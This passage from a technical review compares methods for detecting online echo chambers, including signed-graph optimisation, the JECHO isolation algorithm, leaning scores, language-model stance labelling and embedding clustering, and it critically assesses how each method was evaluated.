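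$$f = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\left(-\frac{1}{4} - \frac{x_i + x_j}{4} + \frac{3\,x_i x_j}{4}\right)$$

No term involves more than two users, so the formula is quadratic. The difficulty is that every x must be exactly 1 or −1. Semidefinite relaxation avoids this constraint by working with a table X that holds the product of x for every pair of users, plus one extra row and column for the terms with a single x. The score is a weighted sum of the entries of X. Any table that comes from an actual group has 1s on its diagonal, is positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues), and has rank one (every row is a multiple of every other).

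Bexeit and colleagues drop the rank condition and keep the rest. The resulting problem is convex, so a search can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. In effect, each user gets a direction in space instead of a yes or no. The solution may not correspond to any actual group, so the researchers take the dominant pattern in the table (its leading eigenvector) and use the signs of its entries to decide who belongs.

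For Bexeit and colleagues' largest network, with 107,614 users, the table would have about 11.6 billion entries. The algorithm solves a series of equations that involve only the existing edges, so it never stores the table. The researchers do not prove how close the resulting group comes to the best possible one.

### Tests of the signed objective

The researchers first hid echo chambers in small artificial networks. In a typical setting, edges joined 90 per cent of pairs inside the hidden group, and 90 per cent of those edges were friendly. Edges joined about 30 per cent of pairs across the boundary, and only 10 per cent of those were friendly. Over 30 repetitions, their method recovered the hidden group better than Louvain, Infomap, Walktrap and other community-detection algorithms. The test is a useful check that the relaxation works, but the researchers built the networks to match the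 objective, gave the method the correct group size, and left out a signed version of Louvain, the one competing algorithm that uses edge signs, because it was too slow.

They then ran the methods on six real networks, always setting the group size to the square root of the number of users, rounded up. For each rival algorithm, they took the smallest community that was large enough and kept the members with the most neighbours. This puts the rivals at a disadvantage, because those members tend to have many neighbours in the part of the community that was cut off, who then count as outsiders.

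The smallest network came from a debate about Russia and Ukraine and had 246 users, so the groups had 16. The data also recorded which users the platform had suspended, but none of the algorithms saw this information. Bexeit and colleagues reasoned that members of an echo chamber would have more contact with suspended users than non-members would. The table gives the edge counts they report and the difference between members and non-members in the average number of replies exchanged with suspended users. The values of f can be calculated from the edge counts if every edge has the same weight. No group had hostile edges between its members.

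| Method | Friendly edges inside | Friendly edges to outsiders | Hostile edges to outsiders | f | Difference in replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bexeit and colleagues | 38 | 120 | 17 | −65 | 2.71 |
| Walktrap | 31 | 134 | 15 | −88 | 2.24 |
| Girvan–Newman | 21 | 197 | 6 | −170 | 1.84 |
| Louvain | 23 | 61 | 3 | −35 | 1.64 |
| Leiden | 26 | 70 | 4 | −40 | 1.23 |
| Infomap | 23 | 57 | 11 | −23 | 0.77 |
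| Signed Louvain | 15 | 8 | 1 | 8 | −0.77 |

The difference of 2.71 replies is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0012), and Bexeit and colleagues present it as independent validation of their objective. I think this validation is much weaker than it seems, because the group with the highest f, from signed Louvain, had the least contact with suspended users, and the three groups with the lowest f had the most. Those three also had the most edges overall. People who reply a lot will also reply more to users who are later suspended, and the test did not control for activity.

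The same calculation raises doubts about the other networks. With equal weights, four of the six have at least one rival group with a higher f than the group found by Bexeit and colleagues' method, although unequal weights could change this for some of those four. The search seems to favour densely connected groups over closed ones.

Three of the six networks (Facebook, Twitter and Google) have no negative edges, so they cannot show hostility to outsiders. On Facebook, the method returned a group of 64 people who had 2,008 of the 2,016 possible friendships among themselves and 9,047 friendships with outsiders. According to SNAP's *Social circles*, the description published with the data, the network combines the friends lists of survey participants. A set of 64 people who nearly all know each other could easily be a school year or a sports club.

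Bexeit and colleagues report that their method consistently finds the groups with the most friendly edges and the best internal connectivity. On a network of posts about Obamacare, however, Walktrap did slightly better on both measures, and its group had 4,089 friendly internal edges against 4,045 for theirs. The group found by Bexeit and colleagues had far fewer friendly edges to outsiders (56,754 against 175,424) and far more hostile ones (10,483 against 383), so it is clearly better by the standard of f. Internal edges and connectivity are odd measures to emphasise in a paper whose main argument is that the boundary matters.

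The fixed size is probably the biggest practical problem. For the 17,399 labelled users in the Italian vaccination debate, the square-root rule would set the group size at 132, whether the real echo chamber had 30 members or 6,000. The method also returns a group of that size when there is no echo chamber.

### Requiring a shared opinion

Safarpoor Dehkordi, Bonchi and colleagues (2026), in *JECHO*, take a different approach, with opinions attached to the users instead of signs attached to the edges. Each user has an opinion o between −1 and 1, and an edge from one user to another means that the first influences the second. A group S is an echo chamber if it meets three conditions:

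- The variance of its members' opinions is below a limit (0.075 in the tests on real networks).
- Its average opinion differs from the population's average by at least a set amount (0.3 in the tests).
- Its isolation score I, the number of edges from members to outsiders divided by the number of edges among members, is low.

The detection problem is to find, among the groups that meet the two conditions on opinion, the one with the lowest I. In the two triangles, each undirected edge counts as one edge in each direction. Each triangle therefore has six internal edges and one outgoing edge, so its I is 1/6. Suppose users 1, 2 and 3 all have an opinion of 0.8 and the others −0.8. The variance within each triangle is then 0 and each average is 0.8 away from the population's, so both triangles qualify. If all six users had an opinion of 0.8, neither triangle would qualify, because its average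 would equal the population's.

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues call the second condition "opinion extremism", but it measures distance from the population's average opinion, which makes it hard for a majority to qualify. If 90 per cent of users have an opinion of 0.5 and the rest −0.5, the average is 0.4. The majority is 0.1 away from it and doesn't meet the condition, however closed the group is, while the minority is 0.9 away and does.

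The isolation score also has a problem with direction, because it counts influence flowing out of the group, but insulation depends on the influence coming in. In a network where influence runs one way, a group that hears from everybody and influences nobody outside would count as perfectly isolated. This makes no difference on Facebook, where friendship is mutual, but it could matter on Twitter. The definition by Wang and colleagues is closer to the idea of insulation because it takes each user's feed into account.

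### Why an exact search is impractical

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues prove that their detection problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the network unless P = NP. They start from the problem of finding the lowest-conductance group with at most half the users, which was already known to be hard. Conductance is the number of edges leaving a group divided by the sum of its members' degrees. *On the NP-Completeness of Some Graph Cluster Measures* proves the result for a version of this problem and notes that many papers had stated it without proof.

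The argument turns any conductance problem into an echo chamber problem:

1. Take a network of n users and give them all an opinion of 0.
2. Add n/2 users (rounded down) with an opinion of 1 and as many with an opinion of −1, none of whom has any edges. The population's average is still 0.
3. Require the group's average to be at least 1/2 away from 0, and set no limit on the variance.

To reach an average of 1/2, a group needs at least as many added users with an opinion of 1 as it has original users. There are only n/2 of these added users, so the group can contain at most half of the original network, and the same holds for −1. The added users have no edges, so including them does not change I. If the original users in the group have conductance c, then I is c/(1 − c), so the group with the lowest I also has the lowest conductance. A fast method for finding echo chambers would therefore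 also minimise conductance quickly.

The proof removes the variance limit, but the same argument works with the limits of 0.075 and 0.3 from the tests if the added users have opinions of 1/3 and −1/3 and there are nine times as many of them.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so the problem may be easier on typical social networks. It still justifies using a method that finds good groups without guaranteeing the best one.

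### Growing a group from one user

The JECHO algorithm starts from single users who look likely to belong to an echo chamber. To choose them, it calculates a Jaccard-based homophily score (JHO). The Jaccard index J of two users is the number of accounts that both have edges to, divided by the number that at least one of them has edges to. The score of user u is

$$JHO(u) = \frac{\sum_v J(u,v)\left(1 - \frac{(o_u - o_v)^2}{4}\right)}{\sum_v J(u,v)}$$

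where v runs over the users that u has edges to. It is an average of how closely u agrees with these contacts, with more weight on contacts who move in the same circles. In the two triangles, user 3 has edges to users 1, 2 and 4. User 3 has a Jaccard index of 1/4 with each of the first two, but shares no contacts with user 4, so the disagreement with user 4 carries no weight and user 3 gets the maximum score of 1.

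Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues prove that an echo chamber contains at least one user with

$$JHO > \frac{3}{4(1 + I)}$$

provided that no two members are on opposite sides of zero and that the average Jaccard index is higher for edges inside the group than for edges leaving it. Two opinions on the same side of zero differ by at most 1, so every contact inside the group counts for at least 3/4 of its weight. And since overlap is higher inside on average, at least one member must have a ratio of outside overlap to inside overlap below I. Combining the two facts gives the bound. For a triangle with I of 1/6, it is about 0.64.

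The theorem is correct but not very informative, because its bound is low. If opinions were spread evenly between −1 and 1 and had nothing to do with the network, the average JHO would be about 0.83, which is more than the bound can ever be. JECHO starts with the highest scores rather than using the bound as a cut-off. The better argument for JHO is that, in most of the researchers' comparisons, starting from users with a high JHO led to more isolated groups than starting from users with many edges or using other scores.

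The algorithm keeps the tenth of users with the strongest opinions and starts from the one with the highest JHO. It adds one user at a time from contacts whose opinions are on the same side of zero as the first user's, giving priority to those with many edges into the group, few edges out of it, a high JHO and a strong opinion. Once the group has ten members, the algorithm records I whenever the two conditions on opinion are met and keeps the best version. It then removes that group's members from the list of starting points and begins again from the next user. The algorithm uses at most 0.5 per cent of users as starting points in small networks and 0.1 per cent in large ones, and returns the most isolated group found from any of them.

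### Tests with simulated opinions

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues compared JECHO with four other methods. One, their own variant, starts from the same users as JECHO but grows the group with personalised PageRank, a random walk that keeps returning to its starting point. SEDA is a detector for signed graphs, and EchoGAE normally compares users by embeddings. Q-Peeling comes from *Q-DISCO* (Chen, Miyauchi and Tsourakakis, 2024), which searches for very dense groups whose opinions lean in a chosen direction.

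A run counted as a success if the method found a group of at least ten users that met the conditions within 12 hours.

| Method | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| JECHO | 94% |
| JHO with personalised PageRank | 70% |
| SEDA | 50% |
| EchoGAE | 29% |
| Q-Peeling | 3% |

JECHO was also fast. On Pokec, a Slovak social network with 1.63 million users, it took an average of 1 hour 47 minutes and found groups with an I of 0.42. The PageRank variant took more than four hours, and its groups had an I of 1.22, which means more edges left the group than were inside it. Q-Peeling found no groups, and SEDA and EchoGAE did not finish within the time limit.

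The success rates are weak evidence of which method is best at finding echo chambers, because the criteria for success come from JECHO's own definition. Q-Peeling, for example, is not designed to limit outgoing edges, so its 3 per cent success rate is unsurprising. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues acknowledge that isolation, their main measure, is JECHO's own objective. They also had to adapt the other methods. They ran EchoGAE without its embeddings, because there were no posts to embed, and ran SEDA with signs calculated from the users' opinions.

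Even on that objective, JECHO didn't always score best. On the Facebook network, SEDA's groups were more isolated under all three ways of simulating opinions, with average I values of 0.26, 0.03 and 0.05 against JECHO's 0.51, 0.09 and 0.06. The Facebook network has a modularity of 0.84, and such clearly separated communities suit methods that divide the whole network. JECHO did better on the Twitter network, which is larger and has less clearly separated communities. Its averages there were 0.15, 0.05 and 0.10 against SEDA's 0.21, 0.11 and 0.40. These averages should be read with some care, because when a method failed on a run, the researchers substituted the score of a single user.

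A more serious problem is that nearly all the opinions were simulated. For all but two networks, the researchers divided the users into neighbourhoods, gave each neighbourhood its own average opinion, and sampled users' opinions around that average. They then adjusted the opinions with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people move towards their neighbours' views. One variant made neighbours even more alike, and another fixed 1 per cent of users at −1 or 1. These steps tie opinion closely to the network. The tests therefore show that JECHO can find isolated, like-minded groups where the simulation has made them likely, but they don't show that any exist among Pokec's 1.63 million users.

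The two exceptions are graphs of about 550 users each, one from Twitter and one from Reddit. *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks* (2017), which used the same data, explains that language-processing tools turned the users' posts into opinions. The tools measured sentiment rather than stance, so a Reddit user's "opinion" is the balance of positive and negative emotion in their posts. The Reddit edges are also a poor measure of social ties, because they join any two users who posted in at least two of the same forums, even if they never had contact.

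On the Reddit graph, only JECHO and SEDA found any qualifying groups, and only for some settings of the limits. On the Twitter graph, JECHO and its PageRank variant found qualifying groups over a wider range of settings than the other methods. Neither graph has labels for real echo chambers, so the groups can't be checked against them.

### Hostile contact with outsiders

The two definitions can give opposite results for people who argue a lot. Suppose every user in one triangle has a hostile edge to every user in the other, making nine hostile edges. For users 1, 2 and 3, f rises to 12, the highest value it can have for three of the six users. But JECHO's formula treats a hostile edge like any other, so I rises from 1/6 to 9/6 and the group appears very open. The Italian vaccine sceptics, who made many critical mentions of the advocates, are a real example.

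Such groups may be common. In *Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation*, Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) studied about 418,000 Dutch Twitter posts on Zwarte Piet, a winter festival character whom white performers traditionally play in blackface. Supporters and opponents of the character were joined by 3.5 per cent of repost links but 64.5 per cent of mention links. The researchers trained a program to classify each mention as positive, negative or unclear, and counted reposts as positive. They found that 81.6 per cent of links between the two camps were negative, compared with 3.4 per cent of links within them.

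This is a good argument for signed edges, and a better test of them than treating every mention as hostile. But the signs are noisy. The people who labelled the training examples agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the program's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.67. The program also received an estimate of each user's stance, so it could have learned to favour the hostile label for edges between the camps, which would inflate the 81.6 per cent. Misreading one friendly edge to an outsider as hostile adds 2 to f, enough to double the score of a triangle in the six-user network.

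## Detection from what people post and share

JECHO needs an opinion for every user, and its tests mostly used simulated opinions. Real opinions have to be inferred from what people write and share. Content-based detectors turn each user's posts into a number or an embedding, then treat users with similar numbers or embeddings as a like-minded group.

### Leaning scores

The simplest such number is the leaning score. Alatawi and colleagues take the usual formula from *The echo chamber effect on social media* (2021), a comparison of more than 100 million pieces of content from several platforms:

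$$x_i = \frac{1}{a_i}\sum_{j=1}^{a_i} c_j$$

User *i* has posted or shared *a* items, each with a score *c*. For news articles, *c* usually comes from a rating of the whole outlet. In *Transformer-Based Quantification of the Echo Chamber Effect in Online Communities* (2024), Ghafouri, Alatawi and colleagues combined the ratings of two websites, AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check, with the party labels of US politicians.

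Suppose an article counts as −1 if it comes from a left-wing outlet, 0 from a centrist one and 1 from a right-wing one. Three invented users have each shared ten articles:

| User | Articles shared | Leaning | Actual view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 left-wing and 2 centrist, all with approval | −0.8 | Left |
| Ben | 5 left-wing and 5 right-wing, all with approval | 0 | Mixed |
| Carla | 1 left-wing with approval, 9 right-wing to mock them | 0.8 | Left |

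Ana and Carla agree, but the score puts them at opposite ends of the scale. Counting each mocked article as −1 would give Carla a leaning of −1, but a program would have to interpret Carla's comments as well as the links to do this. The Italian vaccine sceptics who linked to the national institute of public health would cause the same error.

Outlet ratings are crude even when users share articles sincerely. A right-wing newspaper's football report gets the same score, 1, as an editorial attacking the party it supports. Many users share nothing that has a rating. Ghafouri and colleagues could not calculate leanings for people discussing the SXSW music festival because their posts contained too few political sources.

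Researchers often plot the leanings of all users and take two peaks as a sign of two camps. Impiccichè and Viviani describe a study of Facebook and Twitter that subtracted each user's liberal shares from their conservative ones and treated each of the two peaks as an echo chamber.

Two peaks can also appear by chance if users share very little. Suppose everyone tosses a coin to choose each article from either a left-wing or a right-wing outlet. If each user shares one article, half the users score −1 and half score 1, which looks like perfect polarization. If each user shares ten, only about 2 per cent have a leaning of 0.8 or more in either direction. Studies therefore need a minimum number of items per user, although this excludes the least active people.

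Even real peaks in the distribution of users' opinions show only that opinions differ. To learn who talks to whom, researchers also need to compare users' leanings with those of their contacts.

### From stance labels to groups

Stance detection could handle Carla's case because it labels what a user writes about a target as for, against or neutral. These labels can then serve as item scores of 1, −1 and 0.

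Calderón, Cheng and colleagues applied the idea to echo chambers in *Content-Based Echo Chamber Detection on Social Media Platforms* (2019). According to Impiccichè and Viviani, their model inferred users' stances on topics from their posts, clustered users with similar stances, and combined stance with sentiment in an echo chamber index. The clusters gave some indication of which topics divided users, which a repost graph alone cannot provide. Including sentiment is harder to justify, since people on either side of an issue can write cheerfully or angrily. A later study used the same approach to recommend posts that challenge a user's views.

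Stance detectors of that period usually learned from examples that people had labelled for the specific target. Impiccichè and Viviani left stance methods out of their comparison of detectors because of this dependence on labelled data. Language models have since made the need for labelled data much less of an obstacle. A researcher can give a model the target, the text and a definition of each label, and ask it to choose one. This is called zero-shot classification because the model gets no labelled examples.

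### How accurate stance labels are now

Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, tested five models in this way on 3,006 English texts and 2,584 Chinese conversations. In the conversations, the model had to label the last message, using the earlier ones as context. The F1 score for one label is

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

where TP is the number of texts that correctly received the label, FP the number that wrongly received it, and FN the number that should have received it but did not. The table gives the average F1 over the three labels as a percentage, then counts the errors on the Chinese conversations.

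| Model | F1, English texts | F1, Chinese conversations | "For" and "against" confused | Errors involving "neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.1 | 73.6 | 35 | 620 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.5 | 72.4 | 101 | 609 |
| Jev | 77.9 | 58.4 | 373 | 702 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.0 | 56.9 | 275 | 803 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 73.8 | 53.2 | 462 | 711 |

Models have improved quickly on the Chinese conversations. The best model in the 2025 paper that introduced them scored 43.8, even though it had been trained for the task. The 2026 figures probably understate what the four general-purpose models (all except Jev, which is built for choosing among fixed options) can do, because Li and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. The smaller models do much worse on the Chinese data than on the English, but we can't tell from the test whether the language or the conversational format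 is responsible.

The types of error a model makes matter more for detecting echo chambers than its overall score. GPT-5.6 made 655 errors on the conversations, but it confused the two sides in only 35 of them. A detector that used its labels would rarely put people in the opposing camp. It would more often put neutral people in a camp, or leave out people who belong in one.

The same weakness appears in Arabic. *StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which teams labelled Twitter posts about new targets. They could develop their systems using labelled posts on Covid-19 vaccines, digital transformation and women's empowerment, but were tested on women driving, electric cars and a three-term school year. The best average F1 for the labels "for" and "against" was 0.90 on women driving and 0.94 on the other two. The strongest baseline, an older language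 model given no examples, scored 0.74 and 0.75.

That average ignores posts with no stance. With all three labels included, the winning system on women driving averaged 0.66, which implies an F1 of about 0.20 for posts with no stance. There were just 34 of these, so the figure is imprecise. But Albalawi and colleagues say the most widespread error in the competition was assigning a side to posts that took none, such as news headlines and factual reports. In an echo chamber study, such errors would make the two peaks look higher and the middle emptier than they really are.

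The winning score may also overstate how well the method would work on new topics. The team worked out its pattern of errors from the leaderboard and adjusted its labels accordingly, which a researcher with a fresh set of posts could not do. This advantage was probably small, because the runner-up scored almost as high with a different method.

Surprisingly, systems did better on electric cars and school terms than on women driving, even though women driving is closely related to women's empowerment. Albalawi and colleagues suggest that the debate on women driving contained more sarcasm and conditional support, and that 70 per cent of the posts about school terms were simply against them, but they did not test these explanations. How well systems do on a new topic therefore seems to depend on how people argue about it as well as on its similarity to the training data.

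Even a perfect model would disagree with some human ratings, because people interpret the same text differently. For *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three people and a panel of language models rated the stance of 200 texts that other models had written. The panel's median rating fell on the same side of neutral as the human median for 80.5 per cent of texts. Pairs of human raters agreed on the side 75.9 per cent of the time on average.

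### Political slant in the labels

A model can be accurate overall but lean towards one side. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), one of the researchers labelled 1,473 model-written texts on a seven-step scale and compared the labels with those of Gemma 2, a small language model. Gemma disagreed with the researcher on 562 of the texts, mostly by choosing a more extreme label, typically one step away. On most topics, errors towards either side balanced out. On abortion, however, its labels leaned towards "against" by an average of 0.109 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about a third of a step. A shift of that size would hardly affect the result for one user but could matter in a comparison of two camps.

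Stance scores can also be noisier for one side of a debate than for the other. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) describes a small test on messages about whether human activities cause climate change, in which the scores were reliable for messages that strongly agreed but noisier for sceptical ones. A study using such scores could find more varied opinions among sceptics than among believers, even if both groups were equally varied.

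The choice of model also affects how many people seem to take sides. In *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025), an older Llama model labelled texts neutral so often that it was of limited practical use, while GPT-3.5 used that label much less often.

Averaging over many posts reduces random errors, but not consistent ones. If a model misreads one sarcastic post out of a user's fifty, its estimate of the user's leaning barely changes. But if it misreads everything the user writes, more posts only make the wrong estimate look more certain. The same would happen to a group whose dialect the model handles badly. A check on a few hundred posts should therefore report errors for each camp as well as overall.

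### Choosing the target

A stance label also depends on the target the researcher chose. An Italian parent who supports vaccination but opposes making it compulsory would be in a different camp for each target. Many posts never name the target. In the Arabic competition, people opposed electric cars by complaining about the power grid or the price of batteries, and some systems failed to link these complaints to electric cars.

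One response is to have the model identify the target as well as the stance. *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild* (2026) compares systems that identify both at once with systems that find the target first and then the stance. Identifying the target helps when nobody knows in advance what people will discuss, but it adds another source of error, because the model may pick the wrong target, which makes even a correct stance useless.

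People who share a stance can still hold different opinions. *Towards Quantifying the Distance between Opinions* (Gurukar, Ajwani and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two supporters of Brexit who disagree about its effects on the economy and immigration. One expects it to damage the economy but thinks lower immigration is worth the cost. The other expects prosperity and more immigrants of higher quality.

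Gurukar and colleagues therefore compare what two texts express about the subjects they have in common. Their method finds the subjects in each text, gives each subject a polarity from −1 to 1 according to the sentiment words around it, and matches subjects with similar meanings. If M is the set of matched pairs, the opinion distance is

$$OD = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\left|pol(S_i^1) - pol(S_j^2)\right|}{2|M|}$$

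where S¹ and S² are the subjects in the first and second text. In their example, one text blames video games for violence among young people, and the other reports that computer games can have positive effects. The only match is between "video games" (−1) and "computer games" (1), so the distance is 2/2 = 1, the maximum. If two texts have no subjects in common, the distance is undefined.

The researchers clustered opinions on 18 topics, with an average of 55 opinions per topic. They scored the clusters with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match with the labels and around 0 for random groups. The two main versions of opinion distance averaged 0.20 and 0.22, compared with 0.09 for the best measure of text similarity, a clear improvement but still far from reliable. The test also provides little evidence about cases like Brexit, because nearly all the labels were simply for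 or against. The exception was a set of 25 opinions on abolishing the upper house of the Irish parliament, which experts had sorted into three groups and on which the two versions scored 0.54 and 0.32.

Gurukar and colleagues' method for scoring the polarity of opinions can fail on their own opening example, "In this debate, Hillary looked presidential while Trump came across as manipulative". They point out that swapping the names reverses the opinion without changing the words. Their method divides the score of each sentiment word by the square root of its distance in words from the subject. "Trump" is two words away from "presidential" and four from "manipulative". If the two adjectives are equally strong, both politicians score as positive in both sentences, and the method calculates a distance of 0 between the opposite opinions. It distinguishes the sentences only if "manipulative" is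 between about 1.4 and 2 times as strong as "presidential". An alternative version analysed the grammar of each sentence, which should avoid this problem, but parsing errors made it perform much worse.

### Clustering user embeddings

With embeddings, researchers can compare users without specifying a target or listing subjects. A language model turns each post into an embedding, and the average of a user's post embeddings represents that user. A clustering algorithm such as k-means can then group the users. K-means places k centres among the users, assigns each user to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its users, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Like METIS, k-means returns the requested number of groups even if the users don't naturally divide that way.

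Ghafouri and colleagues used embeddings to measure how uniform a group is. In 2022 they collected reposts about abortion, gun control, the war in Ukraine and the SXSW festival, from between 11,000 and 29,000 Twitter users per topic. They ran Louvain on each repost graph and kept the two largest groups. For a random sample of users in each group, they averaged the embeddings of the latest 200 posts, on any subject, to get 768 numbers per user. Their measure is

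$$echo = \frac{1}{\operatorname{Var}(U)}$$

where U is the set of user embeddings and Var is the variance among users, averaged over the 768 numbers. The more alike the users, the higher the echo.

They measured polarization by training a simple classifier on half of the sampled users and testing how often it correctly predicted the group of each user in the other half. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. In the table, group A is the Democratic side and group B the Republican, except for SXSW, where the groups had no party. The variances are multiplied by 100,000.

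| Topic | Variance, group A | Variance, group B | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 5.8 | 4.8 | 92% |
| Abortion | 7.5 | 5.5 | 89% |
| Ukraine | 7.6 | 6.4 | 86% |
| SXSW | 15.0 | 19.6 | 82% |

The Republican groups were more uniform on all three political topics, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a stronger echo chamber effect. The embeddings seem to reflect politics and not just the subject under discussion. The classifier told opposing sides apart at least 86 per cent of the time, but the Republican gun and abortion groups only 69 per cent of the time. Using the same kind of embeddings, it also separated Republican from Democratic members of Congress with an F1 of 93 per cent, though politicians are probably easier to classify than ordinary users.

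The SXSW result makes the accuracy figures hard to interpret, however. The festival had no political sides, but its two groups were only four points less separable than the two sides on Ukraine. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that differences in location, dialect or daily concerns could produce such a result. Any two communities in a repost graph are likely to differ in some way, so the useful figure is how much more separable a topic's two groups are than any two communities would be.

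Variance has a similar problem. For comparison, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated leaning scores from outlet ratings. These also ranked gun control as the most polarized political topic and Ukraine as the least, but they showed no clear difference in uniformity between Democrats and Republicans on guns or abortion. The researchers argue that embeddings capture more than a single left-right scale, and they point out that Democrats are more ethnically diverse. That may be true, but it weakens the case for calling the result an echo chamber effect, because a group can vary in background, dialect and hobbies and still be unanimous about abortion.

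Conversely, opponents can look alike if they write about the same thing. The title of another 2024 paper, by Ghafouri, Jose Such and Guillermo Suarez-Tangil, illustrates the problem: *"I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza"* ("!=" means "is not equal to"). The paper develops stance-aware embeddings, which should distinguish such sentences. A model of this kind produced the climate scores that were noisier for sceptical messages, so these newer embeddings still need checking on each side of a debate.

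### Quotations, silence and strangers

Quotation is a problem for every method that works from text. Someone who repeats an opponent's claim to refute it uses many of the opponent's words, and the refutation may be a single sarcastic remark. Cleaning the text can make this worse. Ghafouri and colleagues removed links and mentions before computing the embeddings, so a post that said "What a surprise" above a link would have been reduced to those three words.

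People who never post may be numerous, but they have no score because the leaning formula would divide by zero. Most users in Pratelli and colleagues' data had shared no web link, even though all of them were active enough to post. Someone who reads one community every day without posting could be deep inside an echo chamber, and no analysis of posts would find them. If people with strong views post more, those who do post will also look more divided than the whole audience.

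People can agree without any contact. Two parents in Turin and Palermo might post the same arguments against compulsory vaccination because they watched the same television programme. A method that groups users by stance alone, as Calderón and colleagues' did, would put them together, although neither has heard of the other. Ghafouri and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their groups from the repost graph. They used text only to measure how similar the members were.

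## Detection that combines posts, links and the spread of content

Many researchers combine text with links because they cannot tell from text alone whether users are in contact, or from links alone whether they agree. Some also use a post's cascade, which is the set of users who passed it on.

### Comparing users with their neighbours

One approach assigns each user a leaning and checks whether linked users have similar ones. Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2020), in *Echo Chambers on Social Media*, did this for Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab, a barely moderated site that attracted many alt-right users. Their paper is an early version of the 2021 comparison that supplied the usual formula for leaning scores. The 2020 paper covers more than a million users and over a billion items, including interactions. The datasets contain about 103 million posts and comments.

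For each user i, they calculated the average leaning of the neighbours:

$$x_i^N = \frac{1}{k_i}\sum_j A_{ij}x_j$$

A is 1 if user i has an edge to user j and 0 otherwise, and k is the number of edges from user i. In the network of two triangles, suppose users 1, 2 and 3 have a leaning of 0.8 and the others have a leaning of −0.8. The neighbours of users 1 and 2 then have an average leaning of 0.8. User 3 also has an edge to user 4, so the average for user 3's neighbours is about 0.27. Echo chambers should appear as two separate clusters on a plot of users' leanings against their neighbours' average leanings.

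The meaning of an edge differed between platforms, because each one reveals different data.

| Platform | Source of a user's leaning | Meaning of an edge |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Links to rated news outlets | One user follows the other |
| Facebook | Likes on posts by labelled pages | Both users commented on the same post |
| Reddit | Links to rated news outlets | One user replied to the other |
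| Gab | Links to rated news outlets | Both users commented on the same post |

Users discussing abortion on Twitter and vaccines on Facebook fell into two clear clusters. Reddit users formed a single cluster on the left, and Gab users formed one on the right. The Louvain algorithm similarly found like-minded communities across the whole range of opinion on Facebook and Twitter, while on Reddit and Gab the communities within each platform had similar average leanings.

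Cinelli and colleagues then used an epidemic model to simulate how a message would spread. One user starts with the message. At each step, anyone spreading it passes it to each neighbour with a small probability, and stops spreading it with a probability of 0.2. Once nobody is spreading it, the researchers average the leanings of everyone it reached. On Facebook and Twitter, this average was close to the leaning of the user who started the message. On Reddit and Gab, it was about the same whoever started it.

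The simulation includes indirect contacts, which the comparison with neighbours leaves out. But it uses no data on real messages, and it assumes that people are as likely to pass a message to an opponent as to an ally. It therefore describes the network in another way and provides no separate evidence of how posts spread.

The results do not rule out echo chambers on Reddit and Gab, because each had one dominant opinion. Suppose all six users in the two triangles have a leaning of 0.8. Their neighbours then average 0.8, and so do the people that any message reaches, whether the triangles are joined by no edges, one or nine. The method would give the same result for a group that shuts out outsiders and for people who happen to agree but would listen to anyone. Cinelli and colleagues' conclusion does follow from their definition, which requires opposing camps. But left-leaning users were almost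 absent from the Gab data, and the opponents whom Gab's users might be shutting out could be on other platforms.

The researchers added to this problem by analysing three Reddit forums separately: *politics*, *news* and *The_Donald*, which was devoted to Donald Trump. If Trump's supporters talked in one forum and his opponents in another, neither network would show the split. The result for *news* is more convincing, because users there with more extreme leanings still tended to interact with the majority. Even so, the researchers could estimate leanings for only 13 to 20 per cent of users on Reddit and Gab, compared with at least 90 per cent on Facebook and Twitter.

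On Facebook, the method could detect echo chambers too easily. Someone who visits only anti-vaccine pages will like and comment on posts there. The method uses the likes to assign that person an anti-vaccine leaning and the comments to connect them to other visitors, so two people can be connected without ever having talked to each other. Cinelli and colleagues stress that researchers should measure opinion and homophily independently, but here both depend on which pages people choose to visit. The Facebook result is therefore good evidence of selective exposure but weaker evidence of ties between people.

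The researchers also compared news consumption on Facebook and Reddit to check that the choice of topics did not explain the contrast, and found the same pattern. However, the Facebook data came from the pages of 180 outlets across the political spectrum, so users could sort themselves by outlet, while the Reddit data came from a single forum. Cinelli and colleagues take the result as support for the idea that feed algorithms foster echo chambers, but this difference in the data could produce the same result even if algorithms had no effect.

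### Giving more weight to edges between similar users

Content can also change the graph itself before an algorithm divides it. Villa, Pasi and Viviani (2021), in *Echo chamber detection and analysis*, collected posts containing the word "coronavirus" from the first months of 2020. They connected English-language users who had at least three mentions between them, which gave 39,336 users and about 75,000 edges. They then replaced the number of mentions on each edge with a weight based on what the two users wrote:

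$$w_{ij} = 1 + \left(60 - |s_i - s_j|\right) + \left(|T| - |T_i \,\triangle\, T_j|\right)$$

Here s is the average sentiment of a user's posts, scored from −30 to 30 by a program that relies on a list of emotional words. T is the set of all topics in the data, which another program identified from words that tend to occur together. The last term counts the topics that only one of the two users wrote about. METIS then split the graph in two, cutting as little edge weight as possible, so it tended to keep users with similar posts together.

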